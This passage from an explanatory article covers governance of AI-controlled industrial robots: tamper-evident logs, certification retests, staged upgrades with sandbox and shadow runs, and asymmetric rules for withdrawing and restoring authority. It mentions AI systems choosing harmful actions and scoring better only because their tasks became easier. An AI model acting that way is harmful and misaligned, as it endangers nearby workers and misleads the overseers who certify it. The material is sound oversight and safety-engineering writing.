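*Preserving the record* comes first because a restart can destroy evidence. The Mitsubishi robot described earlier clears an interrupted command once the PLC has replied, so a log has to copy the command before then. Eide and Holt want timestamps from a trusted outside clock and logs that reveal tampering, for instance by including in each entry a code calculated from the previous one. They also keep these logs, which nobody may edit, separate from the robot's current status, which reviewers can correct. Logging one reading a second produces about 150 million entries over five years for each quantity measured.

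*Finding the cause* depends on that record. The trade-union article describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI-controlled brake fails to react to a colleague, with no evidence of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Engineers may then replace a camera and return the same faulty model to work. Eide and Holt require any confirmed failure to become a compulsory scenario in the next certification test, so that a robot cannot pass just because the new tasks happen to omit it.

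*Confirming each action* works only for whole task steps. A person can approve "carry this crate to bay 4", but not 50 predicted motions every half second. The lower-level limits and the robot's scanner must keep working while the person decides.

*Supervised operation* gives weaker evidence of a successful repair than it may seem to. Suppose the original fault appeared about once in 1,000 hours. Even if the repair did nothing, the robot would have a 67% chance of completing 400 supervised hours without a recurrence. It would take about 3,000 fault-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Recreating the conditions of the failure several hundred times, on a test site or in simulation, is faster and gives engineers more information.

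If the repair replaces part of the AI system, the new version needs its own checks. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test a staged process for upgrading robot skills. Each new version had to pass compatibility checks, isolated "sandbox" tests and a shadow run, which usually means the software computes actions without controlling the robot. The system then activated and monitored the new version, and could return to the old one.

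Over six rounds of upgrades, robots that installed every new version completed 72.9% of their tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the staged process, they completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. Shadow runs caught the 40% of regressions (changes for the worse) that sandbox tests alone would have missed. When behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version worked in only 79.8% of cases, so operators still need a way to stop the machine.

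One of the compatibility checks in that process is whether the fallback and the safe stop still work with the new version. A faster skill, for example, might leave the arm in positions from which the old fallback cannot recover. Every significant upgrade therefore has to include the withdrawal tests described above.

*Renewing the approval* then issues new authority under a new version number, so that leftover commands stay invalid.

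### Why restoring should be harder than withdrawing

Eide and Holt let a confirmed deviation reduce a robot's authority automatically, but require a person to approve any increase. A mistaken withdrawal usually loses some work, provided it is carried out safely, while a mistaken restoration returns a robot with the same fault to work among people. Good results alone do not justify an increase, since a robot may score better only because its tasks have become easier.

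Restoring authority slowly also creates pressure to avoid withdrawing it. Eide and Holt point out that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems instead of correcting them. Even temporary suspensions can disrupt operations. The fleet of 100 robots with a four-miss lease had a nuisance stop every 28 hours. If each stop led to a week of review, about six robots would be out of use at any time, although nothing was wrong with them.

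The effort needed to restore authority should therefore depend on why it ended. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| Why authority ended | What has to happen first | Who restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link failed briefly | The link is stable and the robot's surroundings are clear | The safety controller, up to three times a shift |
| A monitor raised a false alarm | Someone checks the aisle and the recording | Shift supervisor |
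| The AI system chose a harmful action | The first four steps of the return | Site safety engineer |
| Someone was injured, or nobody can find the cause | The same steps and a new certification | Certifying body and site safety engineer |

The limit of three automatic restorations matters because a link that keeps failing may be faulty or under attack. A supervisor under pressure could also use a quick route instead of the slow one by recording a harmful action as a false alarm. Someone who is not responsible for the shift's output should review a sample of these decisions.

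People have long bypassed protections on industrial robots to get a job done. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off. An American worker was killed in 1984, three weeks after a one-week course in robotics. The worker had bypassed an interlocked gate by crossing the safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor.

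Both men were doing ordinary work, and the protected route was probably slower. Staff who have to clear a blocked aisle while a robot waits for approval will be in a similar position. They need a permitted way to move the robot by hand or at walking pace without restoring the AI system's authority, and they need to have practised it. If the warehouse can run for a day without its robots, the person deciding whether they may return to service will be under less pressure.
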